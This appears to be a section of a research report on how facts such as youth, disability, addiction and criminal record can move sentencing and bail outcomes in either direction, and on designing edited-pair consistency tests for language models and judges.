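The argument for leniency is that young people have less control over their impulses, give in more easily to their friends, and have more time to change. The US Supreme Court relied on this reasoning when it banned the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18, in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), and mandatory life sentences without parole for such crimes, in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012). The same traits can also be used to argue for severity, because someone who is impulsive and easily led is more likely to commit another crime, and prison would confine them during the years when people offend most.

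Risk scores count youth only as a sign that a defendant is more likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Slobogin analysed COMPAS scores for 4,020 Broward County defendants and found that age alone explained 57 percent of the variation in the violence score, while the current charge and criminal record together explained about 20 percent. They report that 18-year-olds scored twice as high as 40-year-olds on average, but this ratio means little because they had added five points to every raw score to make them all positive. In Virginia's risk tool for fraud and larceny, which judges use at sentencing, being 18 rather than 50 adds 21 points, while three or more adult felony convictions add 15.

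Stevenson and Slobogin worry that such scores can turn youth into a reason for blame. They imagine James, an 18-year-old charged with possessing marijuana, and Carl, a 40-year-old charged with aggravated assault and previously convicted of armed robbery. The two could receive the same COMPAS score for violence. A judge who sees only the label "high risk" may take it as a sign of bad character, which might be fair to Carl but not to James. In a survey of Virginia judges, only 29 percent said they were very familiar with their risk tool, so many may not know how much of a score comes from age.

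Sentencing practice doesn't consistently favor younger or older offenders either. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review of about 60 studies, of which 57 percent found longer sentences for younger offenders and 40 percent found longer sentences for older ones. Weak comparisons probably explain some of this disagreement, since the gaps were smaller in studies that controlled better for other differences between offenders.

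The 2016 edition of the US federal guidelines allowed judges to depart from the recommended range because of an offender's youth only if that youth was unusual enough to set the case apart, so a tester can't use the guidelines to decide which way youth should move the sentence in an ordinary case. *Miller* supports a narrow test. If a state requires life without parole for a certain murder, changing the offender's age from 18 to 17 removes the requirement. The judge may still choose that sentence but can't impose a harsher one, because *Roper* rules out the death penalty. A test can therefore require that the sentence not become harsher, even if the 17-year-old is more dangerous.

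### Intellectual disability and childhood abuse

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989) shows what can happen when a court asks how dangerous a defendant is without asking how much he is to blame. Johnny Paul Penry raped and killed a woman in Texas in 1979, while on parole for another rape. His IQ was between 50 and 63, and a psychologist put his mental age at six and a half. His sister testified that their mother had often beaten him over the head with a belt.

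After finding Penry guilty, the jury had to answer three questions:

1. Did he kill deliberately, with the reasonable expectation that someone would die?
2. Would he probably commit further violent crimes that would make him a continuing threat to society?
3. If the victim provoked him, was killing her an unreasonable response?

Three unanimous answers of "yes" meant death, and otherwise the sentence was life in prison. The jury answered "yes" to all three.

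Penry's disability and the abuse could make him less to blame than other murderers. But witnesses on both sides had said that he couldn't learn from his mistakes, which made a "yes" to the second question more likely. The Supreme Court wrote that on this question the disability was "relevant only as an aggravating factor", and it called the evidence a "two-edged sword". The other questions didn't solve the problem, because a juror could believe that Penry had killed deliberately and without provocation and still think that he didn't deserve to die. Texas conceded that a juror who believed he had killed deliberately and was dangerous had no way to act on the view that he didn't deserve to die.

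The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the jury should have received instructions allowing it to spare Penry because of this evidence, and sent the case back for a new sentence. In *Brewer v. Quarterman* (2007), the Court found the same error in another Texas defendant's trial. Under both rulings, jurors must be able to count such evidence in the defendant's favor, but they don't have to choose a lighter sentence, because they may decide that the danger matters more.

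The expected direction of change is clearer for the three questions than for the sentence. If a tester adds Penry's disability to a case, a language model's answer to the danger question should not change from "yes" to "no", and its answer about deliberate killing should not change from "no" to "yes". The choice between life and death had no fixed direction at the time, but it now has one for intellectual disability because the Court banned executing people with that condition in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002). Stevenson and Slobogin note that one reason for the ban was the fear that juries would treat the disability as a sign of future danger.

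No such ban covers people who suffered abuse as children. The Supreme Court says that society has long regarded a disadvantaged background as a reason for less blame, but experiments with members of the public have found the opposite. *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* (Guillen Gonzalez, Bittlinger and colleagues, 2019) describes an American study in which mock jurors gave longer sentences when they learned that the offender had suffered abuse. *To Use or Not to Use*, a survey of people's views on using genetic information in the justice system, cites several earlier studies with the same result. These participants were not judges, and nobody had instructed them on how the law treats such a background. Studies that followed the bail experiment found that language models predict reoffending much as lay people do, so a model might share this tendency to see people who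 were abused as children as more dangerous.

### Mental illness and psychopathy

A severe mental illness can leave someone unable to understand or control what they are doing, which is a reason for leniency. If the illness is likely to last, it may also be a reason to expect more violence.

In *Huckaby v. Florida* (1977), the trial judge accepted that the defendant's serious mental illness reduced his blame, but sentenced him to death partly because the crime was particularly cruel. The Florida Supreme Court reversed the sentence because the cruelty was a direct result of the illness. Stevenson and Slobogin agree, arguing that the same illness can't both lower and raise a person's blame. Their objection doesn't apply to a judge who thinks the illness lowers blame but raises risk.

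Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012), in *The double-edged sword*, tested how judges handle this conflict. They asked 181 trial judges from 19 US states to sentence a man who had savagely beaten a shop worker with a gun during an attempted robbery. All the judges read expert testimony that he was a psychopath, meaning someone who is impulsive, lacks empathy and guilt, and persistently breaks social rules. They also read that the condition was incurable. The researchers then varied two things at random:

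- Half the judges also read that the condition had a biological cause, linked to a gene that affects brain chemistry.
- Half received the evidence from the defense, which argued for a lighter sentence, and half from the prosecution, which argued for a heavier one.

The biological explanation reduced the average sentence from 13.93 to 12.83 years, about 8 percent. When justifying their sentences, 86.7 percent of all judges listed at least one aggravating factor. The biological explanation raised the share who listed a mitigating factor from 29.7 to 47.8 percent. If aggravating factors were equally common among judges who read it, at least a third of that group must have listed both kinds. These figures count every factor the judges mentioned, so they don't show exactly how many considered the biological evidence itself aggravating or mitigating.

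The side that presented the evidence also mattered. *Psychopaths get a break from biology* (Medical Xpress, 2012) reports that about 66 percent of judges listed mitigating factors when the biological explanation came from the defense. Judges who read the explanation gave the man a shorter sentence but did not rate him as less responsible or as having less free will. The Psychologist reports that one judge wrote that the lower blame and the greater danger "balance out". Two opposing effects may likewise cancel out when a language model gives the same sentence before and after such an edit, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the fact had no effect.

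The average also combines states with different results. With the explanation, sentences rose in Colorado, New York and Tennessee, but not by a statistically significant amount. In eight other states they fell or stayed the same, averaging 10.7 years with the explanation and 13.9 without it. That larger gap is misleading because the researchers grouped the states by their results.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether psychopathy itself lengthens a sentence. No group of judges sentenced the same man without the diagnosis, and the roughly nine years that judges reported usually giving for aggravated battery is a poor comparison because this attack was unusually brutal. Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues describe this as one of several criticisms from legal scholars. Another is that telling the judges that treatment was impossible pushed them to think about danger and retribution.

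A disorder could lengthen or shorten a sentence depending on whether it is treatable. *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* argues that people should be lenient if a biological disorder responds to treatment, because the offender then seems both less responsible and less dangerous. If it doesn't respond, the offender still seems dangerous. Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues report that, in that study, evidence of a brain disorder led members of the public to choose shorter prison terms but longer stays in a psychiatric hospital.

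*Neurogenetic evidence in the courtroom* (2015) reports a similar split among 372 German judges who received a version of the psychopathy case. The genetic explanation lowered their estimates of the offender's legal responsibility but did not change the average prison sentence. When the prosecution presented the explanation, 23 percent of the judges committed the man to a psychiatric hospital, compared with about 6 percent otherwise. Fuss (2015), one of the researchers, notes that such a commitment may last much longer than a prison term. A tester who compared only prison sentences would find no effect, even though the evidence led more judges to order a potentially longer confinement.

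Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues then tested 317 German law students on a manslaughter case. Biological explanations again lowered ratings of legal responsibility, but they did not significantly affect the prison sentence or the choice between prison and hospital. The claim that biological evidence leads to more hospital commitments in Germany therefore rests mainly on the trial with judges.

In a more recent American survey, *Bio-behavioral scientific evidence alters judges' sentencing decision-making* (Thomaidou and Berryessa, 2024), 34 judges from 16 states gave lighter sentences in cases with psychiatric evidence. Brain disorders reduced the sentence more than trauma did. The sample is small, and the different results in Germany suggest that the effect may not have the same direction elsewhere.

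### Addiction and intoxication

Addiction can be a reason to give a thief a lighter sentence. Many doctors regard it as a brain disease, and he may steal to pay for drugs that he can hardly stop taking. Treatment might also do more than prison to prevent the next theft. But addiction can also be a reason for a heavier sentence, because he may have chosen to start using drugs and is likely to steal again while he is addicted.

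*Addiction is a brain disease, and it doesn't matter* (Sinclair-House, Child and Crombag, 2019) found that evidence of addiction made magistrates in England and Wales more likely to think about punishment than about rehabilitation. According to the University of Sussex's *Addicted offenders face harsher sentencing*, magistrates generally agreed that addiction is a brain disease when the researchers asked them directly, but didn't treat it as one in sentencing. The study's subtitle attributes this to an earlier choice to take drugs, which "blocks leniency".

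People disagree about whether being drunk or high during the crime makes the offender more or less to blame, so even the sign of ΔB in the formula above is in dispute. Intoxication can weaken self-control and lead someone to act out of character, but it can also show that the person was reckless, since most adults know what drink or drugs may do to them.

English courts used to disagree about how intoxication should affect a sentence. *Intoxication and Sentencing* (Lightowlers, 2025) cites appeal judgments from before 2004, some of which treated it as neutral and others as mitigating. Since 2004, the guidelines for England and Wales have made it an aggravating factor. The current version of that factor applies if the offender took the alcohol or drugs voluntarily and the intoxication contributed to the crime. France and Germany don't treat drunkenness as aggravating, so a tester can't use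 the English rule for cases from those countries.

For an English assault, a tester could add that the offender chose to get drunk and that this contributed to the attack, and then require that the sentence not get shorter. If the tester also adds that he is an alcoholic, it becomes uncertain which way the sentence should move. The Sentencing Council accepts that an addicted person's intoxication may be involuntary, and it would then no longer aggravate the offence. The Council also tells courts to consider how far the offender has engaged with help for the addiction. Lightowlers reports that courts apply leniency for addiction inconsistently and that it varies with the defendant's ethnicity.

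Some critics argue that, even when the offender is not addicted, the English rule that intoxication makes an offence more serious is fair only if he had reason to think he might be dangerous when drunk. Research on actual sentences has found that intoxication sometimes leads to more leniency, depending on factors such as whether the offence was an isolated incident or whether the offender had been drinking with the victim. A model whose judgments violate the English rule therefore departs from the guideline, but not necessarily from what judges do.

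Judges and the public may also disagree about these facts. Warner, Spiranovic and colleagues (2018), in *Aggravating or mitigating*, examined how judges treated mental disorder, intellectual disability, intoxication and drug addiction in 122 sentencing cases in Victoria, Australia. The judges' treatment did not always match the views of 426 jurors from the trials. Asking the public whether a fact should raise or lower a sentence is therefore not a safe way to set the expected answer.

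### Bail

Much of this conflict disappears at bail, because the court is not deciding how much blame the defendant deserves. Youth mostly counts against release. Under the Public Safety Assessment, being 18 adds as many points to the score for risk of a new arrest as three violent convictions. The federal pretrial risk tool gives an 18-year-old two more points than a 50-year-old, the same number it adds for five or more felony convictions.

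In bail decisions, however, a previous case can count in the defendant's favor if they were released and came to every hearing. A defendant with no record has never had the chance to show that they will return to court.

Here is an invented example. Among people with no record, 80 percent are reliable and miss 5 percent of their court dates, while 20 percent are unreliable and miss half. A court that knows nothing else should expect a defendant from this group to miss the next date with a probability of

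0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 14 percent.

A previous case in which the defendant attended all four hearings lowers the estimated risk. An unreliable person would attend all four only about 6 percent of the time, and a reliable one about 81 percent. The chance that the defendant is unreliable therefore falls from 20 to about 2 percent, and the chance of missing the next date falls to about 6 percent. Even if people with a previous case were twice as likely to be unreliable to begin with, the chance of missing the next date would be only about 7 percent.

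A judge worried mainly about flight could have a good reason to release the person with the longer record if that person had attended court in earlier cases. The Public Safety Assessment would miss this because it does not count attendance in a defendant's favor. The 2023 bail experiment avoided the clearest form of this problem because its prompt left out court attendance.

A new fact can also give the court another option. If a tester adds a drug addiction, the defendant may seem more likely to offend again, but may also qualify for release to a treatment programme. In some places, an addiction or a mental illness can make a defendant eligible for diversion, in which prosecutors suspend or drop the case if the defendant completes a programme. If a model's output changes from detention to release after such an edit, the change may reflect a safer alternative to jail. Whether the edit should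 make the judgment harsher or more lenient depends on the options available to the local court, which a short description of the defendant usually leaves out.

### One edit with two right directions

A test case might describe a 30-year-old man with no criminal record who commits a violent robbery. A tester could then copy the case and change only his age, to 19.

Before trial, the Public Safety Assessment gives the younger man two more points than the older man for risk of a new arrest, because he is under 23. For risk of a new violent arrest, it gives him 3 points instead of 2, because he is under 21 and his offence is violent. A model that estimates risk should therefore not give him a lower score than the older man.

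After his conviction, the court has to choose a prison term. Suppose it thinks his immaturity calls for 9 months less because he is less to blame, and his higher risk calls for 6 months more to protect the public. The table uses these numbers as ΔB and ΔR in the formula from the start of the section.

| Output | Purpose | Change when 30 becomes 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Points for a new arrest | Predicting risk | 2 points higher |
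| Prison term | Blame only | 9 months shorter |
| Prison term | Public protection only | 6 months longer |
| Prison term | Both, with equal weight | 3 months shorter |
| Prison term | Both, with double weight on protection | 3 months longer |

When a fact raises risk but lowers blame, and the law bases the sentence on blame, the model should give a higher risk score and a shorter sentence. A tester who expected both outputs to move the same way would wrongly report one of them as a violation. If the law lets both blame and risk affect the sentence without fixing their weights, neither a shorter nor a longer sentence is a mistake.

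The tester therefore has to specify both the output and the purpose before deciding whether a fact should raise or lower that output. The prompt "What sentence should this man receive?" doesn't specify a purpose, so the model's answer might be based on blame for the 30-year-old and on public protection for the 19-year-old. The difference between the two sentences would then reflect a change of purpose as well as the effect of age.

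## How consistently judges weigh criminal history and aggravating facts

Two judges who weigh blame and danger differently will give the same 19-year-old robber different sentences, and the law may allow both. Their disagreement doesn't show whether either judge would punish him less if his record were longer. Fluri and colleagues gave the edited pairs in their 2023 bail experiment to a language model and not to judges, so a human baseline would have to test this.

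### Disagreement, noise and violations

The sentence that judge j gives in case x can be written as

s = fⱼ(x) + e.

Here fⱼ(x) is the average sentence the judge would give if they decided the case afresh many times, and e is the difference between that average and the sentence they give on a given day.

Judges disagree with each other if fⱼ(x) differs from one judge to the next. A single judge is inconsistent over time if e varies a lot. The economist Mullainathan describes both problems in American courts and notes that behavioral scientists call the day-to-day variation "noise". A monotonicity violation is a different problem, in which one judge gives the worse version of a case the lighter sentence.

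Noise can cause a violation even if the judge weighs the facts sensibly. Suppose a judge adds three months on average for one more conviction, but the judge's sentences for the same file follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months. If the judge decides the two versions on different days, the version with the extra conviction will get the shorter sentence about 36 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of one month, this will happen about 2 percent of the time. A researcher would need several decisions from the same judge on each version to separate noise from a real tendency to give shorter sentences for longer records.

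### Fifty judges and the same files

The largest part of the evidence concerns disagreement among judges. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes an experiment with 50 federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, more than a decade before the federal sentencing guidelines took effect. The judges received five presentence reports a week for six weeks. Probation officers prepare these reports for the court, covering the crime and the defendant's background. No judge received the file of a defendant they had sentenced in real life. The judges returned 1,442 of 1,465 files.

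The first twenty files were real cases with the names, places and dates changed. The researchers chose them to reflect the ordinary work of these courts. The table shows six of them and omits fines and any supervision after prison.

| Offence | Previous convictions | Lightest sentence | Middle sentence | Heaviest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate lending and tax crimes | 3 | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
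| Bank robbery | 3 | 5 years | 10 years | 18 years |
| Selling heroin | 7 | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
| Theft from an interstate shipment | 0 | Probation | 3 years | 7½ years |
| False tax returns | 1 | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years |
| Possessing heroin | Over 20 | Probation | 1 year | 2 years |

The disagreement was widespread, not confined to a few eccentric judges. In the bank robbery case, a quarter of the judges gave 15 years or more and another quarter gave seven and a half years or less. In the heroin possession case, ten of 39 judges gave the maximum of two years, while five gave only probation. The judges disagreed about whether to send the defendant to prison in 16 of the 20 cases, and in 12 even without the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case.

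Partridge and Eldridge considered whether the experiment exaggerated the problem. The judges knew that no one would go to prison, so they may have taken less care, and a few gave unlawful sentences. But for eight common types of crime, the spread was much the same when the researchers counted only judges with more than five years on the federal bench. The experiment also removed one real source of disagreement by giving every judge the same report, since probation officers may describe similar defendants differently. The researchers concluded that the spread was a reasonable approximation of what happened in court. Parole would have reduced its effect, though. Sentences in the extortion case ranged from 3 to 20 years, but the defendant could first ask for parole after 1 year under the shortest sentence and after 6 years and 8 months under the longest.

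Sentencing guidelines have not removed the differences between judges. TRAC's *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations*, an analysis of hundreds of thousands of federal court records, reports large gaps between judges' typical sentences, including for drug crimes in the same Texas district. But unlike the judges in the 1974 experiment, these judges sentenced different defendants, so differences between the cases may account for part of the gaps.

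### Strict in one case, lenient in another

Partridge and Eldridge ranked the 50 judges from harshest to most lenient in each of 13 cases. Many judges' ranks varied widely from case to case, whereas they would have stayed roughly the same if judges differed only in how strict they were. Of the 50, 29 judges had an average rank within three places of the middle, but 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. One judge gave the second-harshest sentence in one case and the most lenient in another. Only two judges were consistently harsh, and only one was consistently lenient.

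The judges therefore rank the cases differently. One might punish the tax offender more than the heroin user, while another does the opposite. Neither judge violates monotonicity, because a tester's ordering doesn't rank a tax crime against drug possession, or a felony charge against two extra convictions.

Partridge and Eldridge point out that each judge could have had a rational and consistent explanation for all 13 sentences. Some of the movement could also have been noise, and the experiment can't separate the two because each judge sentenced each file only once.

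### Turning dismissed charges into convictions

The last ten files came closer to a direction test. Each had two versions that differed in one respect, and the researchers randomly split the judges between them. In one case, the defendant had been arrested four times. In the milder version, one arrest led to a small fine and the other three ended in dismissal. In the worse version, two of those three arrests led instead to convictions, one with a year's probation and the other with a month in jail.

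Judges who saw the worse version gave markedly harsher sentences. Nine of their 23 sentences were harsher than every sentence for the milder version, and the difference was statistically significant. Some of the difference may be due to the judges themselves, since these judges had also tended to be harsher in most of the first twenty cases, when everyone saw the same files.

Of the sentences for the worse version, 39 percent were harsher than any the other group imposed. If the two groups were otherwise alike, this implies that around 39 percent of judges would have given a harsher sentence because of the convictions. It leaves open what the remaining judges would have done. Some might have ignored the convictions or even given a lighter sentence.

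The same numbers show how much a sentence depends on the judge. If one randomly chosen judge sentenced the man with the convictions and another sentenced the man with the dismissals, the first man would get the harsher sentence in at least 298 of the 529 possible pairings, or 56 percent. Any pairing in which he got the lighter sentence would be unfair to the other man, but it would not be a violation, because no single judge would have made both decisions.

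Another file had a larger edit, in which three arrests had led to an acquittal, a dismissal and a pending case in one version, and to a three-year prison term, a small fine and a three-month prison term in the other. The judges' decisions did not differ significantly between the two versions. But the defendant was also addicted to narcotics, and the researchers could compare only 22 sentences because so many judges wanted more information. A gap between groups of judges also generally had to reach about 40 percentage points to count as significant. The result is therefore poor evidence that the judges ignored the convictions.

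### Two answers from the same judge

In three of the ten cases, the researchers also asked the judges how their own sentence would change if one fact were different. This produced edited pairs in which the same judge gave both answers. Two of the questions compared pleading guilty with going to trial. Courts often reduce sentences for guilty pleas, so a plea should not make the sentence harsher. The third question added a heroin addiction, which could count for or against the defendant, to a case of selling heroin.

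| Change to the case | Same sentence | Harsher | More lenient | No usable comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial instead of a guilty plea | 27 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Guilty plea instead of a trial | 24 | 0 | 19 | 4 |
| Defendant addicted to heroin | 15 | 1 | 5 | 22 |

None of the 76 usable answers about pleas moved in the wrong direction, and about two-thirds showed no change. The judges were much more willing to reduce the sentence for a plea in one case than to increase it for a trial in the other, and Partridge and Eldridge could not explain why.

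These are the most direct human figures in the study, but they are too few to show that judges are more consistent than GPT-3.5. On a rough count, the model failed 1 percent of the pairs it could have failed in the bail experiment. If judges failed at that rate, there would still be about a 47 percent chance of finding no violations in 76 pairs. The comparison also favors the judges, because the question was on the same sheet as the request for the original sentence, so they could see exactly what had changed and adjust their answer. Their replies therefore show what effect they thought a guilty plea should have, and they might have followed that policy less reliably with two separate files a month apart.

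The answers on addiction fit the idea that the same fact can push a sentence in either direction. Among judges who gave a definite new sentence, five became more lenient and one became harsher. Twelve of the judges whose old and new answers could not be compared wanted to commit the defendant for observation before deciding. Four of those twelve had originally given him probation, so the researchers suggest that commitment could count as a harsher response. In two other cases, separate groups of judges saw versions that differed in how they described the defendant's addiction. The median sentence was the same for both versions, perhaps because opposing effects cancelled out.

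### Simple rules for bail

When a case is adjourned, English magistrates can release the defendant unconditionally, release them with conditions, or keep them in custody. In *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Dhami (2001) studied these decisions using judgement analysis, which uses a person's decisions to infer which facts influenced them. She combined it with research on simple heuristics, rules of thumb that use only a few facts. In many of these rules, a single fact decides the outcome regardless of the others.

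Here is an invented rule of this kind:

1. If the defendant has broken bail before, detain them.
2. Otherwise, if the charge is serious, detain them.
3. Otherwise, release them.

A magistrate who followed this rule would never release a person because of an extra conviction. But if a test added convictions without adding a breach of bail, all of his passes would be vacuous, because the added convictions would not affect his decisions. Fluri and colleagues suggested that a simple rule might also explain why GPT-3.5 had fewer violations on bail decisions than on forecasts.

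Researchers disagree about whether someone's decisions alone can show that they are using a simple rule. Dhami and Peter Ayton compared how well different rules matched magistrates' decisions. Bröder, in *Bailing and jailing the unknown way*, applied their procedure to simulated data and argued that conclusions drawn from the procedure are not valid.

Suppose another magistrate gives 3 points for a previous breach of bail, 3 for a serious charge and 1 for a long record, and detains anyone with at least 3 points. This magistrate would make the same decision in every possible case as the one who follows the rule above, although only the magistrate using points considers the length of the record, so no collection of bail decisions could tell them apart.

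How the magistrates think matters less for a direction test than for psychology. Both are monotone, and neither ever changes a decision because of a long record. A court could find out whether convictions affect bail by editing the record, even if it didn't know how the magistrates reason.

### What court records can show

Studies of real decisions avoid the artificial setting of an experiment. In *An observational study of bail decision-making*, researchers watched the first court appearances of 648 defendants in Perth, Australia. Legal factors contributed significantly to the bail decision, and non-legal factors did not. This suggests that the courts generally responded to relevant facts, though some individual decisions may still have gone the wrong way.

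Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used New York records to ask whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges. They faced the usual problem that nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. To address it, they relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random and on some judges being more lenient than others.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. The researchers can remove the ten defendants whom the algorithm rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90, leaving 80, the same number the stricter judge released. They have records of how all 80 behaved, because the lenient judge released them. If this group committed fewer crimes than the stricter judge's 80, the algorithm made better choices about whom to detain.

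The judges did worse than the algorithm. They released many defendants it had rated as very high risk and, according to Mullainathan, who worked on the study, jailed low-risk people at the same time. In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, Sunstein (2019) attributes much of the algorithm's advantage in predicting flight to judges giving too much weight to the current offence, which he calls "Current Offense Bias".

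A judge can give too much weight to the charge and too little to prior convictions without ever violating monotonicity. Suppose the true risk is the seriousness of the charge plus twice the number of priors, but the judge scores defendants by three times the seriousness plus the number of priors, and detains anyone who scores at least 8.

| Defendant | Seriousness of charge | Priors | True risk | Judge's score | Decision |
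|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | Detain |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 9 | 7 | Release |

The judge detains the safer person and releases the more dangerous one, even though adding a prior or making the charge more serious always raises the judge's score. The mistake is in how much weight the judge gives each fact relative to the others, which a direction test is designed not to check. The New York findings are therefore a serious criticism of how well judges predict risk, but they are not evidence that judges treat people more leniently for having committed more crimes.

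### Why records can't replace an edited pair

A court record contains the judge's decision about a person with a particular criminal history, but not what the judge would have decided that day if the person had had another prior conviction. Randomly assigning cases to judges makes their caseloads comparable, but it doesn't randomize defendants' criminal records, so people with three priors may still differ from people with two in age, charge and much else.

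A researcher can look for two defendants who appeared before the same judge and match on every recorded field except priors. If the one with the longer record got bail and the other did not, the judge may have known something that the database leaves out, for example that the first defendant's sister was in court and had offered him a room. The judge may also have simply decided differently from one day to the next.

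Even when the groups are perfectly comparable, release rates can hide reversals, just as average sentences can. If a judge releases 70 of 100 people with two priors and 60 of 100 otherwise similar people with three, the extra prior might have led to ten new detentions and no new releases, or to 25 new detentions and 15 new releases. Each of those 15 releases would violate monotonicity.

### Judges who also see a risk score

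Courts are more likely to give judges a risk score than to replace them with a program, so judges' inconsistency can affect how the score is used. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about a defendant's crime, criminal history and social background. Some also saw an estimate of how likely the defendant was to reoffend.

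| | Jailed without the estimate | Jailed with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |
| Relatively poor defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |

The judges were more lenient toward the poor defendant than the affluent one, but the reverse was true when the file included the estimate. One possible explanation is that judges first saw poverty as a reason for less blame, while the estimate may have led them to see it as a sign of risk. A tester who changed only the defendant's wealth would have found opposite average effects depending on whether the file included the estimate.

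Albright found that recommendations can affect bail decisions independently of the risk prediction behind them. In Kentucky, a recommendation for leniency raised the use of lenient bail by 50 percent. She attributes this to judges facing milder consequences for a mistake if they followed the official advice. But judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores.

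Because Albright compared different people, other differences between the cases could explain part of that gap. Still, if judges treat two people with the same score differently, their final decisions may not be monotone in criminal history even if the score is. A judge could follow a lenient recommendation for the person with the longer record and override it for the person with the shorter one.

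### Predictions by lay people

Mallari and colleagues compared language models with human predictions from *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018). The 400 participants each judged 50 defendants and were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

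Others have questioned how far this result extends. Bansak (2018) reanalysed the same data in a comment, *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* tested people on three additional datasets, and algorithms beat them on all three. The gap was especially large when participants, unlike those in the original study, were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Algorithms also did better than people when both received more facts about each defendant.

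Judges don't normally get such immediate feedback, so the original study gives a generous estimate of how well people predict unaided. Participants also had no decision to make. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) raises this as a limitation of studies with online workers, but argues that the workers' accuracy can still serve as a benchmark for experts.

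The study measured accuracy, but a researcher could also search its data for monotonicity violations. Each participant's 50 descriptions form 1,225 pairs, so the 400 participants provide 490,000 pairs in total. The researcher couldn't rank the two defendants in most of these pairs, but if only one in a thousand were usable, there would still be 490 in which to check whether a participant predicted reoffending only for the defendant with the better record.

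Feedback would complicate the results. A participant might predict that a man with two priors will reoffend, learn that he did not, and raise their threshold for predicting reoffending. If the participant then predicts that a similar man with three priors will not reoffend, the pair counts as a violation, even though the participant may have applied a monotone rule each time and changed only the threshold. A language model that receives each description in a separate conversation can't adjust to feedback in this way, so a fair comparison would need human answers collected without feedback.

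## Designing a direction test for risk and sentence outputs

A direction test depends on its edited pairs of cases, whether a judge, an online worker or a language model answers the questions. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model ever gives a burglar in England and Wales a shorter sentence for having a longer criminal record. In the first case, a 30-year-old man with no previous convictions is convicted of breaking into a closed shop at night and taking tools worth £2,000.

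### Choosing the output and the facts

The tester could ask the model for several kinds of answer about this man:

| Output | Example of a violation when the record gets longer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Prison becomes a community sentence | Most changes are too small to alter it |
| Risk category | High becomes medium | Small changes still disappear |
| Probability of another offence | 60 percent becomes 55 percent | A small fall may be noise |
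| Sentence in months | 18 months becomes 16 | Fines and community sentences don't fit the scale |

Probabilities can show changes that don't appear in the final decision. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested three programs that choose remedies for customers' complaints about financial companies. One of them, Jev, gives a probability for each of three remedies (no action, a non-monetary remedy, or money). When an edit strengthened the customer's case, the average remedy implied by these probabilities rose in 98 percent of complaints, but the most likely remedy rose in only 69 percent. Because customers receive a remedy rather than a probability, a tester should always score the output that people will be subject to. The probabilities are useful for finding faults that don't show in the decision.

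The prompt should also state the purpose of the judgment. A tester who wants only a prediction can ask, "How likely is this man to commit another offence within two years?" In the burglar example, the tester asks for a sentence in months under the law of England and Wales.

The tester next lists the facts that, under that law, move a sentence in only one direction. These include recent burglary convictions and voluntary drunkenness that contributed to the crime. Age, addiction and a long record of minor convictions are left out because each can raise or lower a sentence under English law. The tester then writes four versions of the case, with zero, one, two and three burglary convictions in the last four years. These give six pairs to compare and show at which added conviction any fall in the output occurs.

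### How edits go wrong

The safest edit changes one number in a line that every version contains, such as "Burglary convictions in the last four years: 0". Other edits can easily change more than the tester intended.

Some edits produce an impossible record. Adding ten adult convictions and two completed five-year prison terms may be plausible for a man of 45, but not for one of 19. Dates can also conflict. A man who began serving a three-year sentence six months ago could hardly have burgled a shop last week. *Responsiveness Verification* shows how to write down limits that rule out such records. For data on 29,400 people from New York State, it specifies whether each fact can change, its lowest and highest values, and whether it can only rise or only fall. It also allows limits that involve several facts at once, which a tester could use to keep the total time served below the number of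 years since the defendant became an adult.

Some edits meant to make a case more serious make it less serious, as when a felony charge of writing bad cheques replaces a misdemeanor assault. An American tester would do better to keep the crime and change its scale, for example by raising the value of stolen goods until the theft becomes a felony.

An edit can also change the length or tone of the text. If the original omits the burglar's record and the copy adds "He has shown once again that he has no respect for other people's property", a longer prison term might be a response to the insult. The tester can check for an effect of length by adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length to another copy, such as one about what else the shop sells. Even careful instructions may not prevent changes of tone. Priest told a language model to alter the facts of complaints without changing their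 wording or tone, and reports that the edits were mainly but not exclusively factual.

Faulty edits are common in tests of language models. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* describes a manual check of more than 900 apparent violations, of which only 62 percent were genuine. Faulty edits were the most common cause of the false alarms. In one case, a program meant to add a harmless typing mistake turned "the capital of Chile" into "the apitpul of Chile".

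Rerunning a test does not expose a faulty edit. When the researchers repeated the failed tests until each had run ten times, 46 percent of the false alarms caused by faulty edits failed every time, compared with 21 percent of the genuine violations. This is expected, because a model that correctly reads a badly edited case will keep giving the answer that the test counts as wrong.

### Having lawyers confirm the order

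Before running the model, the tester should show each pair to at least two lawyers who practise in that jurisdiction. The lawyers should see the two versions in random order and say which one calls for the harsher outcome, whether the two are equal, or whether the law doesn't rank them. The tester keeps only the pairs that all the lawyers rank the same way.

A second form can record whether the edit is believable. Wang and colleagues had a language model rate each proposed edit of a criminal case from 0, for clearly unreasonable, to 3, for a small change that fits the case naturally. The model also had to list the facts that the edit must not contradict and rate the risk of a conflict as low, medium or high. Lawyers could fill in the same form for the edit to the burglar's case.

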